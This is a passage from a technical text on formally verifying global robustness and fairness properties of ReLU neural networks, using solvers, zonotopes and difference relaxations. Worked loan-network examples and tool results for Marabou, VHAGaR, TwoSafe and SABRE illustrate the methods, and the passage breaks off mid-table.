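Consider a loan network with a single hidden unit. Its inputs are monthly income *x*, in thousands of dollars from 0 to 10, and gender *g*, which is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman. The logit for approval is *y*, the logit for rejection is always 0, and the network approves if *y* > 0. As in the previous section's two-class example, its confidence exceeds 0.75 when *y* is above 1.10 or below −1.10.

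Suppose we want to prove that the network never approves a man with more than 75% confidence while rejecting a woman with the same income. The solver receives these constraints:

- First copy: a = x + g − 4, h = max(0, a), y = h − 1
- Second copy: a′ = x′ + g′ − 4, h′ = max(0, a′), y′ = h′ − 1
- Input relation: x′ = x, 0 ≤ x ≤ 10, g = 1, g′ = 0
- Negated conclusion: y > 1.10, y′ ≤ 0

The last line describes a violation because solvers look for values that satisfy all constraints at once. Any values the solver finds are a counterexample, and if it shows that none exist, the property holds. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) encoded global robustness in the same way, with two copies of the network and a negated conclusion.

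Everything here is linear except the two maxima. Each ReLU unit is either inactive, with a ≤ 0 and h = 0, or active, with a ≥ 0 and h = a. Once we choose a case for each unit, only linear constraints remain.

| First copy | Second copy | What the constraints require | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | either | −1 > 1.10 | none |
| active | inactive | x > 5.10 and x ≤ 4 | none |
| active | active | x > 5.10 and x ≤ 5 | none |

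The property therefore holds. If we lower the confidence threshold to 0.70, the condition y > 1.10 becomes y > 0.85, and the last row requires x > 4.85 and x ≤ 5. An income of 4,900 dollars satisfies both. The network approves a man who has that income, with 71% confidence, and rejects a woman who has the same income.

A full fairness proof at 0.75 needs three more queries, one with the genders swapped and two for confident rejections. Swapping the genders gives no violation, because a woman's score is never higher than a man's at the same income. The two rejection queries also have no solution, because *h* cannot be negative and *y* therefore never falls below −1. The network is thus provably fair at a threshold of 0.75. It still approves men who earn between 4,000 and 5,000 dollars and rejects women with the same incomes, but its confidence in those decisions never exceeds about 73%.

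### Networks that generate and check the pairs

Many verifiers accept only a box of inputs and a simple condition on the output, so they cannot take an input relation as a separate constraint. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) builds the relation into the network instead. A small hand-built network in front of the copies generates their inputs, and another behind them checks their outputs.

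For robustness, the generator takes an input *x* and a shift *τ* whose components each lie between −ε and ε. It returns *x* and *x* + *τ*, clipping the second to the input domain. Clipping requires only minima and maxima, which ReLU units can compute exactly because max(a, b) = max(0, a − b) + b. The checker returns one number, which is negative exactly when the inputs and outputs violate the property. The verifier then only has to prove that this number is never negative over a box.

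In the loan example, the generator turns an income *x* into the two applicants (*x*, 1) and (*x*, 0). The checker can compute max(1.10 − y, y′), which is negative only if the man's score exceeds 1.10 and the woman's is below 0. Its lowest value over all incomes is 0.05, so the property holds. With 0.85 in place of 1.10, the lowest value is −0.075, so the property is violated.

Boetius and Leue's fairness generator produces one input for each value of the sensitive feature, so with five ethnic groups the combined network contains five copies of the original. Boetius and Leue give similar constructions for Lipschitz constants, the abstaining classifiers of the previous section, and monotonicity, the requirement that raising one input never raises a chosen output. They leave experiments to future work.

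### How solvers search the cases

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver decides whether a formula that combines logic with arithmetic has a solution. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced an SMT solver for linear arithmetic with ReLU constraints. It extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear problems that adjusts the values of variables until all constraints hold. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, the extended algorithm lets a unit's input and output temporarily violate the ReLU constraint. For example, it might assign a = −1 and h = 3, then repair the mismatch. It splits a unit into its active and inactive cases only when necessary.

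The solver also derives bounds that can show whether a unit is active without a split. In the loan example, y > 1.10 implies h > 2.10, so the first unit must be active. Then x = h + 3 > 5.10, so a′ > 1.10 and the second unit must also be active. Therefore h′ > 1.10, but y′ ≤ 0 requires h′ ≤ 1. This contradiction proves the property without any splits.

Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, works similarly. It is sound and complete for networks built from piecewise-linear functions, such as ReLU and the maximum.

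A mixed-integer solver handles the same cases with variables that can only be 0 or 1. For the man's copy of the loan network, *a* lies between −3 and 7. A binary variable *b* and four linear constraints reproduce the ReLU unit:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ a, h ≤ 7b, h ≤ a + 3(1 − b).

If b = 1, they force h = a, and if b = 0, they force h = 0. The woman's copy has its own binary variable.

Mixed-integer solvers can also maximize or minimize a quantity. Suppose we want the highest score *y* at which the network approves a man and rejects a woman with the same income. The solver first lets the binary variables take any value between 0 and 1. The resulting linear problem is easy to solve, and its maximum is y = 2.5, at x = 5 and b = 0.5. The network can't actually produce a fractional *b*, but dropping the restriction cannot lower the maximum, so the true answer is at most 2.5.

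Any real counterexample gives a lower bound. At an income of 4,500 dollars, the man scores 0.5 and the network rejects the woman, so the answer is at least 0.5. The solver next examines b = 0 and b = 1 separately. The first case gives y = −1, which is below 0.5, so the solver discards it. The second gives y = x − 3 − 1 with x ≤ 5, so y is at most 1. An income of 5,000 dollars reaches this value, so the search ends.

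### The worst case and two copies

A network with *n* ReLU units has up to 2^n combinations of active and inactive units, and a solver may have to check a linear problem for each. Two copies have 2n units and up to 2^(2n) combinations, the square of the number for one copy. With 20 units per copy, about a million combinations become about a trillion. Boetius and Leue's network for five ethnic groups has up to 2^(5n) combinations. Checking the ten pairs of groups separately would involve at most 10·2^(2n) combinations, which is far fewer for all but the smallest networks.

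Katz and colleagues describe the verification of ReLU networks as NP-complete, though strictly this is the complexity of deciding whether a counterexample exists. Given a list of the active units, a linear solver can quickly check whether it leads to a counterexample, but no known method finds such a list efficiently in every case. The opposite question, whether the property holds for all inputs, is coNP-complete.

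Later work shows that verification remains hard even when the network's shape is restricted. According to *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024), verification is coNP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that it is coNP-complete for ReLU networks only four units wide. For networks applied repeatedly to their own output, even approximating the worst-case output to within an error below one quarter is NP-hard.

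These three results concern ordinary properties. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* proves that verifying global robustness, when defined as a bound on the change in output, is also coNP-complete for ReLU networks. Comparing pairs of inputs therefore does not move the problem to a harder complexity class, even though it squares the number of cases.

The hardness proof starts from 3-SAT, the standard problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies *k* clauses, each with three alternatives. The proof converts the problem into a network that outputs 0 for some input. If the clauses can all be satisfied, another input gives an output of *k*; otherwise, the output never exceeds *k* − 1. Verifying that the output never varies by more than *k* − ½ is therefore equivalent to proving that the clauses cannot all be satisfied. In this proof the two inputs can be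 any distance apart, but rescaling the inputs extends it to any fixed tolerance above zero.

Worst cases do not predict how long a solver will take on a trained network. Boetius and Leue suggest that real networks use only a small part of their possible combinations. Still, in 2017 Katz and colleagues found that Reluplex could verify local robustness for networks with several hundred units, but global robustness only for networks with a few dozen.

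They consider the second copy a smaller obstacle than the size of the input domain. If incomes in the loan example range only from 4,900 to 5,100 dollars, *a* lies between 1.9 and 2.1 for a man and *a*′ between 0.9 and 1.1 for a woman. Both units are then always active, so there are no cases left to split. Over the full range of incomes, the input bounds alone don't determine whether each unit is active.

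Katz and colleagues therefore recommended focusing for now on a local property that limits how much the output can change around chosen inputs. Checking even this property could be slow. They tested five inputs on one of the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, which have 300 ReLU units each. The slowest proof took more than ten hours of sequential computation, or about two and a half hours on five machines.

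### Replacing softmax with simpler functions

The confidence threshold of Athavale and colleagues uses the softmax function, which contains exponentials. Marabou accepts only piecewise-linear constraints, so they approximate softmax in two steps.

Let z_i be the logit of class *i* among *n* classes, and let *M* be the highest of the other logits. Dividing the softmax formula through by e^(z_i) gives

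softmax_i = 1 / (1 + Σ_{j≠i} e^(z_j − z_i)).

The sum has n − 1 positive terms. The largest is e^(M − z_i), so the sum lies between this value and n − 1 times this value. It follows that

1 / (1 + (n − 1)·e^(M − z_i)) ≤ softmax_i ≤ 1 / (1 + e^(M − z_i)).

With the sigmoid function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), these bounds become

σ(z_i − M − ln(n − 1)) ≤ softmax_i ≤ σ(z_i − M).

Athavale and colleagues mistakenly print the lower bound with a plus sign before the logarithm. If there are three classes with equal logits, each has a probability of 1/3. The formula above gives σ(−ln 2) = 1/3, but the printed one gives σ(ln 2) = 2/3, which is too high to be a lower bound.

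Their error estimate is consistent with the correct sign. For the winning class, let m = e^(M − z_i), which is at most 1. The gap between the two bounds is

(n − 2)·m / ((1 + m)(1 + (n − 1)·m)),

and it is largest at m = 1/√(n − 1), where it equals (n − 2)/(√(n − 1) + 1)². This is 0 for two classes, about 0.17 for three and 0.33 for five. For ten classes, as in digit recognition, it would be 0.5. Athavale and colleagues say that their method can handle only networks with two to five outputs for this reason.

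The second step replaces the sigmoid with 35 straight segments that differ from it by at most 0.005. This increases the error by at most 0.01.

To prove a property for confidence above κ, they lower the threshold in the query by the error bound. With three classes, a proof for 0.999 uses a threshold of about 0.828. This is safe but stricter than necessary, because the gap shrinks at high confidence. If the true confidence exceeds 0.999, *m* is below about 0.001 and the lower bound is above 0.998, so lowering the threshold to 0.998 would be enough, apart from the error in the sigmoid.

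Marabou also has no operation that returns the class with the highest output, so Athavale and colleagues run separate queries for each class *c*, requiring that *c* have the highest output in the first copy but not in the second.

### Results on credit and criminal justice data

They tested networks with up to 50 neurons on four public datasets. Three of the networks had two classes, and the one trained on COMPAS had three. The fairness results for German Credit (1,000 loan applicants) and COMPAS were as follows.

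| Network | Sensitive feature | Threshold κ | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | gender | 0.5 | proved | 10 s |
| German Credit | age | 0.5 | proved | 11 s |
| COMPAS | gender | 0.5 | violated | 7 s |
| COMPAS | ethnicity | 0.5 | violated | 18 s |
| COMPAS | ethnicity | 0.99 | violated | 26 s |
| COMPAS | ethnicity | 0.999 | proved | 171 min |

The last proof had to rule out every case and took about 400 times as long as the search at 0.99, which could stop at the first violation it found.

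The German Credit fairness proofs cover almost every input because there are two classes and the confidence threshold is 0.5, but the robustness result for the same network probably covers none. Athavale and colleagues found robustness violations at thresholds below 0.7 and proved robustness from 0.75 upwards, at every distance they tried up to 1. If all features run from 0 to 1, any two inputs are within a distance of 1, so the proof means that any input with a confidence above 0.75 has the same class as all other inputs. But the violations at lower thresholds show that the network predicts both classes, so the property can hold only if no input has a confidence above 0.75.

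The two-class network for Adult, a census dataset used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, raises a similar doubt. Athavale and colleagues report that it is robust for any confidence above 0.5. If the solver treated its features as continuous, the network must predict the same class for everyone, as the previous section explained. Its accuracy of 77% is consistent with this, since about three quarters of the people in the dataset earn $50,000 or less.

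The COMPAS thresholds for ethnicity also need careful interpretation. When Athavale and colleagues ran the real network on Marabou's counterexample, the network's confidence was 0.969. They conclude that the network is fair above 0.999 and unfair below 0.969, and they reach no conclusion for thresholds in between. If that counterexample came from the query at 0.99, the approximation had overestimated the confidence, which the formula with the wrong sign can do but a correct lower bound cannot. Overestimating confidence would not invalidate the proof at 0.999, because it makes the query cover more inputs than necessary. A greater concern is that the sigmoid approximation can be wrong by 0.005, five times the distance from 0.999 to 1.

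It is also unclear whether the network's confidence exceeds 0.999 on any input. This would require the winning logit to lead every other by more than 6.9, whereas a confidence of 0.969 guarantees a lead of only about 3.4. A solver could check this by searching for such an input with one copy of the network. If it found none, the 171-minute proof would provide no information about how the network treats ethnicity.

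### Bounds that tighten until time runs out

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen avoid the softmax function by measuring confidence with the margin between logits, which is piecewise linear. Their tool, VHAGaR, computes the minimal globally robust bound, the smallest margin at which a given change cannot alter any input's classification. Mixed-integer solvers cannot handle a condition on every input in a continuous range, so VHAGaR instead searches for the largest margin at which a counterexample exists. The two margins differ only by the smallest step the computer can represent.

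The encoding contains two copies of the network, one for the original image and one for the changed image. As in the search for the highest score in the loan example, the solver keeps an upper and a lower bound on the answer, so a user can stop it at any time and still have a valid interval. No change of the given kind can alter the class of an image whose margin is above the upper bound. The lower bound comes from a real counterexample.

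VHAGaR speeds up the search in two ways. The first uses relations between the copies. If the change blackens one pixel, all other pixels are equal in both copies, and so are the hidden units that depend only on those pixels. Such a pair of units needs one binary variable instead of two. The blackened pixel can only become darker, so a unit in the first hidden layer that gives it a positive weight cannot have a higher output in the second copy. VHAGaR passes these equalities and inequalities from layer to layer, and can solve smaller optimisation problems to find more of them.

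The second is an attack that starts from up to 10,000 images with a wide range of margins. It adjusts each image together with the change applied to it, to find high-margin images that the network still misclassifies after the change. The highest margin found gives the solver an initial lower bound. The counterexamples also indicate which units are likely to be active in the optimal solution. These hints affect only the search order, so they cannot make the result unsound.

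Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen tested networks with 20 to 2,077 neurons that classify digits, clothing or small colour photographs. They compared VHAGaR with Marabou, allowing three hours for each pair of original and target classes. The table gives average bounds for some of the digit networks, as percentages of the largest margin each network can reach.

| Neurons | Change to the image | VHAGaR's bounds | VHAGaR's time | Marabou's bounds |
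|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | each pixel by up to 0.05 | 57–58% | 3.9 min | 30–157% |
| 550 | each pixel by up to 0.05 | 23–44% | 180 min | 3–181% |
| 550 | 9×9 black square near the centre | 36% | 1.2 min | 10–195% |
| 2,077 | each pixel by up to 0.05 | 25% | 4.9 min | 0–304% |
| 2,077 | brightness raised by up to 0.1 | 9–13% | 88 min | 7–328% |

An upper bound above 100% guarantees nothing, because no image has such a margin. Across all experiments, the gap between the bounds averaged 1.9 percentage points for VHAGaR and 154.7 for Marabou, and VHAGaR was about 130 times faster. The comparison somewhat favours VHAGaR, because Marabou answers yes-or-no questions and Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen had to find its bounds by binary search. VHAGaR also ran its attacks on a machine with eight high-end graphics processors.

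For a 3×3 black square on the 550-neuron network, the full VHAGaR tool found the exact bound of 9% in 0.9 minutes. With only the basic two-copy encoding, the solver had narrowed the bound to between 4% and 24% after three hours. Most of the improvement in this case came from the relations between the copies, since a version with those relations but without the attack also took 0.9 minutes.

The difficulty of a proof depends on more than the number of neurons. For pixel changes of up to 0.05, VHAGaR solved the 2,077-neuron network in five minutes but had not closed the gap on the 550-neuron network after three hours. The type of change also matters. A black square leaves most of the image untouched, which gives many equalities between the copies, whereas a small change to every pixel gives none at the input.

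Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen also estimated the bounds by sampling 70,000 images from each dataset. For a ten-degree rotation on the 2,077-neuron network, the most confidently classified sampled image whose classification the rotation could change had a margin of 15% of the maximum. VHAGaR found a counterexample with a margin of 79%. On average, its lower bounds were about nine times as high as those from sampling. Some of this difference comes from meaningless images that no user would submit, because the exact search covers every possible combination of pixel values.

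## Bounding the difference between two runs of a network

An exact solver may have to check every combination of active and inactive units. A verifier can avoid this by over-approximation, which means computing a set that contains every output the network can produce and possibly some that it cannot. If nothing in the set violates the property, the property holds. A violation may be spurious, because the network may be unable to produce that output. Such a verifier is sound and fast, but it often fails to prove properties that compare two runs unless it also bounds the difference between them.

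The loan network from the previous section shows why. It gives each applicant the approval score y = max(0, x + g − 4) − 1, where *x* is monthly income in thousands of dollars, from 0 to 10, and *g* is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman. A man's score lies between −1 and 6, and a woman's between −1 and 5. Both ranges are exact, but they don't show whether the network is fair, because they allow a score of 6 for a man and −1 for a woman with the same income.

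The difference is more informative. At equal incomes, the value entering the ReLU unit is exactly 1 higher for the man. A ReLU unit can shrink a difference but cannot enlarge or reverse it, so his score is between 0 and 1 higher than hers. If the network approves him with more than 75% confidence, his score is above 1.10, so hers is above 0.10 and the network approves her too. This proves the property without splitting into cases. At a threshold of 70%, we know only that his score is above 0.85 and hers is above −0.15, so the proof fails, as it should, because the network violates the property at this threshold.

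### Intervals and zonotopes

The simplest over-approximation gives every unit a lower and an upper bound, calculated from the previous layer's bounds. These intervals ignore relations between units. Athavale and colleagues use a small example with two inputs between 0 and 1, two hidden units ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and an output that adds them. The values entering the hidden units lie in [0, 2] and [−1, 1]. The sum of these two values is 2x₁, which lies in [0, 2], but adding their intervals gives [−1, 3].

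A zonotope keeps such relations. It describes each value as a centre plus multiples of shared noise terms e₁, e₂, …, each of which can be anything from −1 to 1. Here x₁ = 0.5 + 0.5e₁ and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.5e₂, so

- x₁ + x₂ = 1 + 0.5e₁ + 0.5e₂
- x₁ − x₂ = 0.5e₁ − 0.5e₂

Adding these two lines cancels e₂ and leaves 1 + e₁, which has the correct range of 0 to 2. Zonotopes represent every linear step exactly. The range of a value is its centre plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of its noise coefficients.

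ReLU units are not linear over their whole range. If the bounds show that a unit is always active or always inactive, the unit is stable and a zonotope can still represent it exactly. An unstable unit, whose input *z* can lie on either side of 0, needs a linear relaxation: two straight lines that enclose the bent ReLU curve. If *z* lies between *l* and *u*, with l < 0 < u, and λ = u/(u − l), then

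λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ λz − λl.

The hidden unit that receives x₁ − x₂ is unstable, with l = −1 and u = 1. Its output lies between z/2 and z/2 + 0.5, so the zonotope represents it as z/2 + 0.25 + 0.25e₃, where the new noise term e₃ stands for the unknown position between the two lines. The network's output becomes 1.25 + 0.75e₁ + 0.25e₂ + 0.25e₃, which ranges from 0 to 2.5. The true maximum is 2, and intervals would give an upper bound of 3. Athavale and colleagues allow for twice as much error in their version of this calculation and also get 3.

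The extra noise terms loosen the bounds when a verifier compares two runs. Suppose both runs receive the same input. Each run needs its own error term for the unstable unit, say e₃ and e₄, because the verifier approximates the runs separately. Subtracting one output from the other leaves 0.25e₃ − 0.25e₄, which ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, so the verifier cannot even prove that identical inputs give identical outputs. In a deep network, every unstable unit adds errors of this kind.

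### A relaxation for the difference

Let *a* and *a*′ be the inputs to the same ReLU unit in two runs, and *h* and *h*′ its outputs, with Δa = a − a′ and Δh = h − h′. Δh equals Δa if the unit is active in both runs, equals 0 if it is inactive in both, and lies between 0 and Δa if it is active in only one. So Δh is always between 0 and Δa, inclusive.

On a graph of Δh against Δa, the possible points fill two triangles that touch at the origin. Linear methods need a single region with straight sides and no dents. If Δa lies between *l* and *u*, with l < 0 < u, the smallest such region is a trapezium:

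l·(u − Δa)/(u − l) ≤ Δh ≤ u·(Δa − l)/(u − l).

The gap between these two bounds is at most the largest possible difference between *a* and *a*′. By contrast, the error in relaxing a single run depends on how widely *a* varies over the whole input domain. If *a* ranges from −1.5 to 1.5 but *a* and *a*′ never differ by more than 0.15, relaxing a single run leaves a gap of 0.75 between its lines, while the gap for the difference is 0.15.

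This relaxation comes from *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* (Wang, Huang and Zhu, 2022). Earlier encodings connected the two copies of a network only at their inputs and outputs. Wang and colleagues also connected them at every hidden unit, with one variable for the difference before the ReLU and another for the difference after it.

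They illustrate the gain with a network that has two inputs between −1 and 1. Its hidden units receive a₁ = x₁ + 0.5x₂ and a₂ = −0.5x₁ + x₂, and its output is ReLU(h₁ − h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the hidden units' outputs. If each input changes by up to 0.1, the output changes by at most 0.2. A layer-by-layer analysis of the separate copies bounds both hidden outputs, and therefore the final output, between 0 and 1.5. This gives a bound of 1.5 on the change in output, which is 7.5 times too large.

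If the inputs change by d₁ and d₂, the difference variables are Δa₁ = d₁ + 0.5d₂ and Δa₂ = −0.5d₁ + d₂. Both lie between −0.15 and 0.15, and so do Δh₁ and Δh₂, so the output changes by at most 0.3. This bound is still too high because the two extremes cannot occur together. Δa₁ reaches 0.15 only if both inputs rise by 0.1, and then Δa₂ is 0.05, not −0.15.

A linear solver that works on all layers at once can take this into account. The relaxation gives Δh₁ ≤ Δa₁/2 + 0.075 and Δh₂ ≥ Δa₂/2 − 0.075, so

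Δh₁ − Δh₂ ≤ 0.75d₁ − 0.25d₂ + 0.15 ≤ 0.25.

After relaxing the last ReLU unit as well, Wang and colleagues obtain a bound of 0.275 on the change in output.

### Bounds for networks with thousands of units

For larger networks, Wang and colleagues solve many small problems instead of one large problem. They work layer by layer and bound each unit using a block of the preceding two or three layers. They relax most units in a block but keep binary variables for those where the relaxation is loosest. Solving time can then grow exponentially only with the number of units that keep binary variables.

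They first tested networks that predict the fuel consumption of cars, allowing each input to change by 0.001. With 16 hidden units, Reluplex took eight hours, an exact mixed-integer solver took 0.8 seconds and their method took one second. With 64 hidden units, neither exact method finished within a day, while theirs took 50 seconds. On the four networks with a known exact answer, their bounds were about 13% to 40% too high.

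The method took between three and five hours on three networks for handwritten digits, with 1,416 to 5,824 hidden units and pixel changes of up to 2/255. Wang and colleagues had no exact answer for comparison, so they searched near real images for large changes in output. For one output of the largest network, they found a change of 0.519 and proved that no change exceeds 1.521, so the true maximum is between these values.

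If all ten outputs had bounds of about 1.5, an image would be certain to keep its class only if its highest output exceeded the next by more than 3. How many images meet this condition depends on how large the network's margins usually are.

A bound on output change is more directly useful in a controller. Wang and colleagues simulated a car that follows another and estimates the distance from camera images. They proved that changing every pixel by up to 2/255 alters the estimate by at most 0.0568. The network's own error was at most 0.0730 on their dataset, so the total error there is at most 0.1298. A separate analysis of the controller showed that the car stays safe if the error is below 0.14. This safety argument may fail on images outside the dataset, where the network's own error could exceed 0.0730. In over 1,000 minutes of simulated driving with adversarial changes of up to 2/255,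 the total error never exceeded 0.14. With changes of up to 10/255, about 17% of the simulations became unsafe.

Banerjee, Xu and Singh refined the approach in 2024 with a verifier called RaVeN. As Fukuda and colleagues describe it, RaVeN propagates bounds on the differences through the layers but also uses the bounds on each run. If these show that a unit is inactive in both runs, the difference after the ReLU is exactly 0, even if the trapezium would allow a wider range. If the unit is active in both, the difference passes through unchanged. If it is active in the first run and inactive in the second, the difference equals the first run's value. RaVeN needs a relaxation only when the bounds leave the unit's state undecided in at least one run.

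### Encoding pairs of nearby inputs exactly

Differential verification compares two networks on the same input, for example an original and a compressed version. VeryDiff, a tool from 2025, does this with three zonotopes, one for each network and one for the difference between them. Athavale and colleagues adapted it to global robustness in TwoSafe, which runs one network on two different inputs. TwoSafe must therefore allow the inputs to differ by up to ε, whereas their difference in VeryDiff is always zero, and this is surprisingly hard to express with zonotopes.

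For a single input between 0 and 1, with ε = 0.1, the verifier needs expressions for *x*, *x*′ and Δ = *x* − *x*′ that cover exactly the pairs in this range at most 0.1 apart. Athavale and colleagues describe several encodings that fail to do this.

- **The same noise term for both inputs.** Let x = x′ = 0.5 + 0.5e₁ and Δ = 0.1e₂. The range of Δ looks right, but *x* and *x*′ are always equal, which contradicts it. The pair 0 and 0.1 is missing, so the encoding is unsound.
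- **Separate noise terms.** Let x = 0.5 + 0.5e₁ and x′ = 0.5 + 0.5e₂. Subtracting gives a difference of up to 1, ten times too large. One could instead set Δ = 0.1e₃, but then nothing connects the difference to the inputs, and later calculations that combine them lose precision.
- **An extra noise term for the second input.** Let x = 0.5 + 0.5e₁ and x′ = x + 0.1e₂. This covers every required pair, but *x*′ can now be anything from −0.1 to 1.1. The verifier might report a violation at x = 0 and x′ = −0.1, which is outside the domain. Shrinking the shared part to 0.4e₁ keeps *x*′ inside but restricts *x* to values between 0.1 and 0.9, which is unsound.

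Their solution divides the distance equally between the two inputs:

- x = 0.5 + 0.45e₁ + 0.05e₂
- x′ = 0.5 + 0.45e₁ + 0.05e₃
- Δ = 0.05e₂ − 0.05e₃

The shared part, 0.5 + 0.45e₁, ranges from 0.05 to 0.95. Each input can independently differ from it by up to 0.05. Athavale and colleagues call the result a differential halo zonotope because the reachable inputs form a halo around the shared point.

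Both inputs stay between 0 and 1 and are never more than 0.1 apart. Every pair that meets these conditions is also included. If the pair's midpoint lies between 0.05 and 0.95, it can serve as the shared point. If the midpoint is below 0.05, neither input can exceed 0.1, so 0.05 is close enough to both to serve as the shared point. The same argument works at the upper end. Athavale and colleagues checked the general version of this proof with Isabelle, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

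The exact encoding also makes later steps more precise. TwoSafe's treatment of ReLU units uses expressions such as Δ − 0.5x. With separate noise terms and Δ = 0.1e₃, the computed range of this expression is −0.6 to 0.1, whereas the halo encoding gives the true range, −0.55 to 0.05.

### Checking the outputs and splitting the domain

TwoSafe propagates the three zonotopes through the network and then considers each pair of different classes. For the two-sided confidence property, it uses a linear solver to check whether any values of the noise terms satisfy the bounds on the difference while giving one class a sufficient lead in the first run and the other class a sufficient lead in the second. The required lead is ln(κ/(1 − κ)), or about 2.20 for κ = 0.9. For the one-sided property, the other class only needs to have the highest score in the second run.

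A confidence above κ always implies a lead of at least this size, so the check is sound. With more than two classes, an input can have such a lead without a confidence above κ, so TwoSafe also has to rule out some pairs that the property would allow.

If the solver finds a possible violation, TwoSafe runs the network on the corresponding inputs. If the violation is real, the search ends. Otherwise, TwoSafe splits the problem in two and tries again with tighter bounds.

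A verifier can check a local property by cutting the box of inputs in half and checking each half separately, but this is unsound for properties of pairs of inputs because it misses pairs that straddle the cut. If a verifier cuts the range from 0 to 1 at 0.5 and compares inputs only within each half, it never compares 0.48 with 0.55, so a classifier that changes its decision at exactly 0.5 could pass in both halves.

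TwoSafe divides the range of a noise term instead. If it cuts e₁ at 0, the shared point lies between 0.05 and 0.5 in the lower part and between 0.5 and 0.95 in the upper part. The inputs range from 0 to 0.55 in the lower part and from 0.45 to 1 in the upper. The pair 0.48 and 0.55 has its midpoint at 0.515, so it belongs to the upper part. No pair is lost because the two input ranges overlap between 0.45 and 0.55.

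### What TwoSafe proved

Athavale and colleagues tested four networks, with a limit of two hours and 32 GB of memory:

- Law has 4 inputs, 7 hidden units and 2 classes, and predicts whether law students will pass the bar exam.
- LHC has 16 inputs, 80 hidden units and 5 classes, and identifies particles at CERN's Large Hadron Collider.
- ACAS Xu, the aircraft network, has 5 inputs, 300 hidden units in six layers and 5 classes.
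- HAR, the activity-recognition network, has 561 inputs, 500 hidden units and 6 classes.

The table compares TwoSafe with the solver-based method from 2024. A time means that the tool proved the property, unless the table says otherwise.

| Network | ε | κ | TwoSafe, one-sided | TwoSafe, two-sided | 2024 method, one-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.001 | 0.6 | 1.3 s | 2.0 s | 2.2 s |
| LHC | 0.001 | 0.7 | time-out | time-out | spurious violation |
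| LHC | 0.001 | 0.8 | time-out | 58 s | spurious violation |
| LHC | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.7 s | 38 s | spurious violation |
| LHC | 0.001 | 0.99 | 2.4 s | 5.4 s | time-out |
| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 0.6 | time-out | 6,914 s | time-out |
| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 0.7 | 6,742 s | 6,355 s | time-out |
| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 0.99 | 182 s | 146 s | time-out |
| HAR | 0.001 | 0.6 | 1.4 s | 11 s | out of memory |
| HAR | 0.01 | 0.6 | out of memory | violated, 11 s | out of memory |
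| HAR | 0.01 | 0.8 | time-out | time-out | out of memory |
| HAR | 0.01 | 0.99 | 2.5 s | 7.2 s | out of memory |

The spurious violations come from the 2024 method's approximation of softmax. Athavale and colleagues report an approximation error of up to 0.40 for five classes. For LHC at a threshold of 0.7, neither tool established whether the network is robust.

The one-sided property implies the two-sided one, so some of the gaps in the table can be filled by combining its entries. TwoSafe ran out of memory when checking the one-sided property for HAR at ε = 0.01 and κ = 0.6, but the violation it found of the two-sided property shows that the one-sided property fails too. For LHC at 0.9, the one-sided proof took 0.7 seconds and made the 38-second check of the two-sided property unnecessary.

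Network size was a poor guide to how difficult a proof would be. TwoSafe did not split the domain in any of its successful HAR proofs, even though the HAR network has the most inputs and hidden units. On ACAS Xu, the two-sided proofs needed 2,838 splits at a threshold of 0.99 and 168,798 at 0.6. One possible reason is that approximation errors accumulate over ACAS Xu's six hidden layers. Another is that the HAR network was trained with L1 regularisation, which pushes many weights towards zero and tends to make verification easier.

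Whether TwoSafe can prove a property also depends on the permitted distance, ε. HAR's inputs run from −1 to 1, so ε = 0.01 is 1/200 of a sensor's range. At this distance, TwoSafe proved the one-sided property only at the highest threshold tested, 0.99. At ε = 0.001, it proved the property at every threshold from 0.6 upwards.

### Splitting on the sign of a difference

Verifiers for local robustness usually improve their bounds by branch and bound. They split an unstable unit into its active and inactive cases, neither of which needs a relaxation, and repeat this on any case they have not yet proved.

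SABRE, the tool of Fukuda and colleagues, splits on the difference variables instead. It first runs RaVeN. If the bound on the change in output is too high, SABRE tests the worst pair of inputs on the real network. If that pair does not violate the property, SABRE chooses a hidden unit and considers the cases Δa ≥ 0 and Δa ≤ 0 separately. In the first case, 0 ≤ Δh ≤ Δa, which describes one of the two triangles exactly, so SABRE no longer needs the trapezium. If Δa could be equally large in both directions, the split halves the area that the relaxation allows.

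A single split is enough for the small network of Wang and colleagues, where the relaxation allowed Δh₁ − Δh₂ to reach 0.25. If Δa₁ ≥ 0, then Δh₁ ≤ Δa₁, and the bound becomes

Δh₁ − Δh₂ ≤ Δa₁ − Δa₂/2 + 0.075 = 1.25d₁ + 0.075 ≤ 0.2.

If Δa₁ ≤ 0, then Δh₁ cannot be positive, and the same calculation gives less than 0.14. The output therefore rises by at most 0.2, and exchanging the two runs shows that it also falls by at most 0.2, which is the exact bound.

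In larger networks, splitting on the sign of Δa cannot determine Δh exactly. If Δa is positive, Δh can still lie anywhere between 0 and Δa. SABRE is therefore incomplete, meaning that it can run out of useful splits without finding a proof or a real violation. Fukuda and colleagues accept this because they expect most hard problems to reach the time limit first.

The order of the splits matters a lot, so SABRE estimates how much each split would tighten the final bound. It uses the dual of the linear problem, a related problem in which each hidden unit contributes a separate term. The estimates take very little computation because these terms are already available from the previous step.

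Fukuda and colleagues tested SABRE on 817 problems. The task in each was to determine whether an output could change by more than a given amount when the inputs changed by at most ε. Time limits ranged from seven minutes for ACAS Xu to two hours for the hardest image problems. MNIST-F is a fully connected network for handwritten digits, and MNIST-C is a convolutional one. CIFAR contains small colour photographs, and GTSRB contains images of German traffic signs. The last column gives the results of two methods that split individual units instead of differences.

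| Dataset | Neurons | Problems | Solved by RaVeN | Added by SABRE | Added by splitting individual units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 305 | 230 | 42 | 67 | 9–12 |
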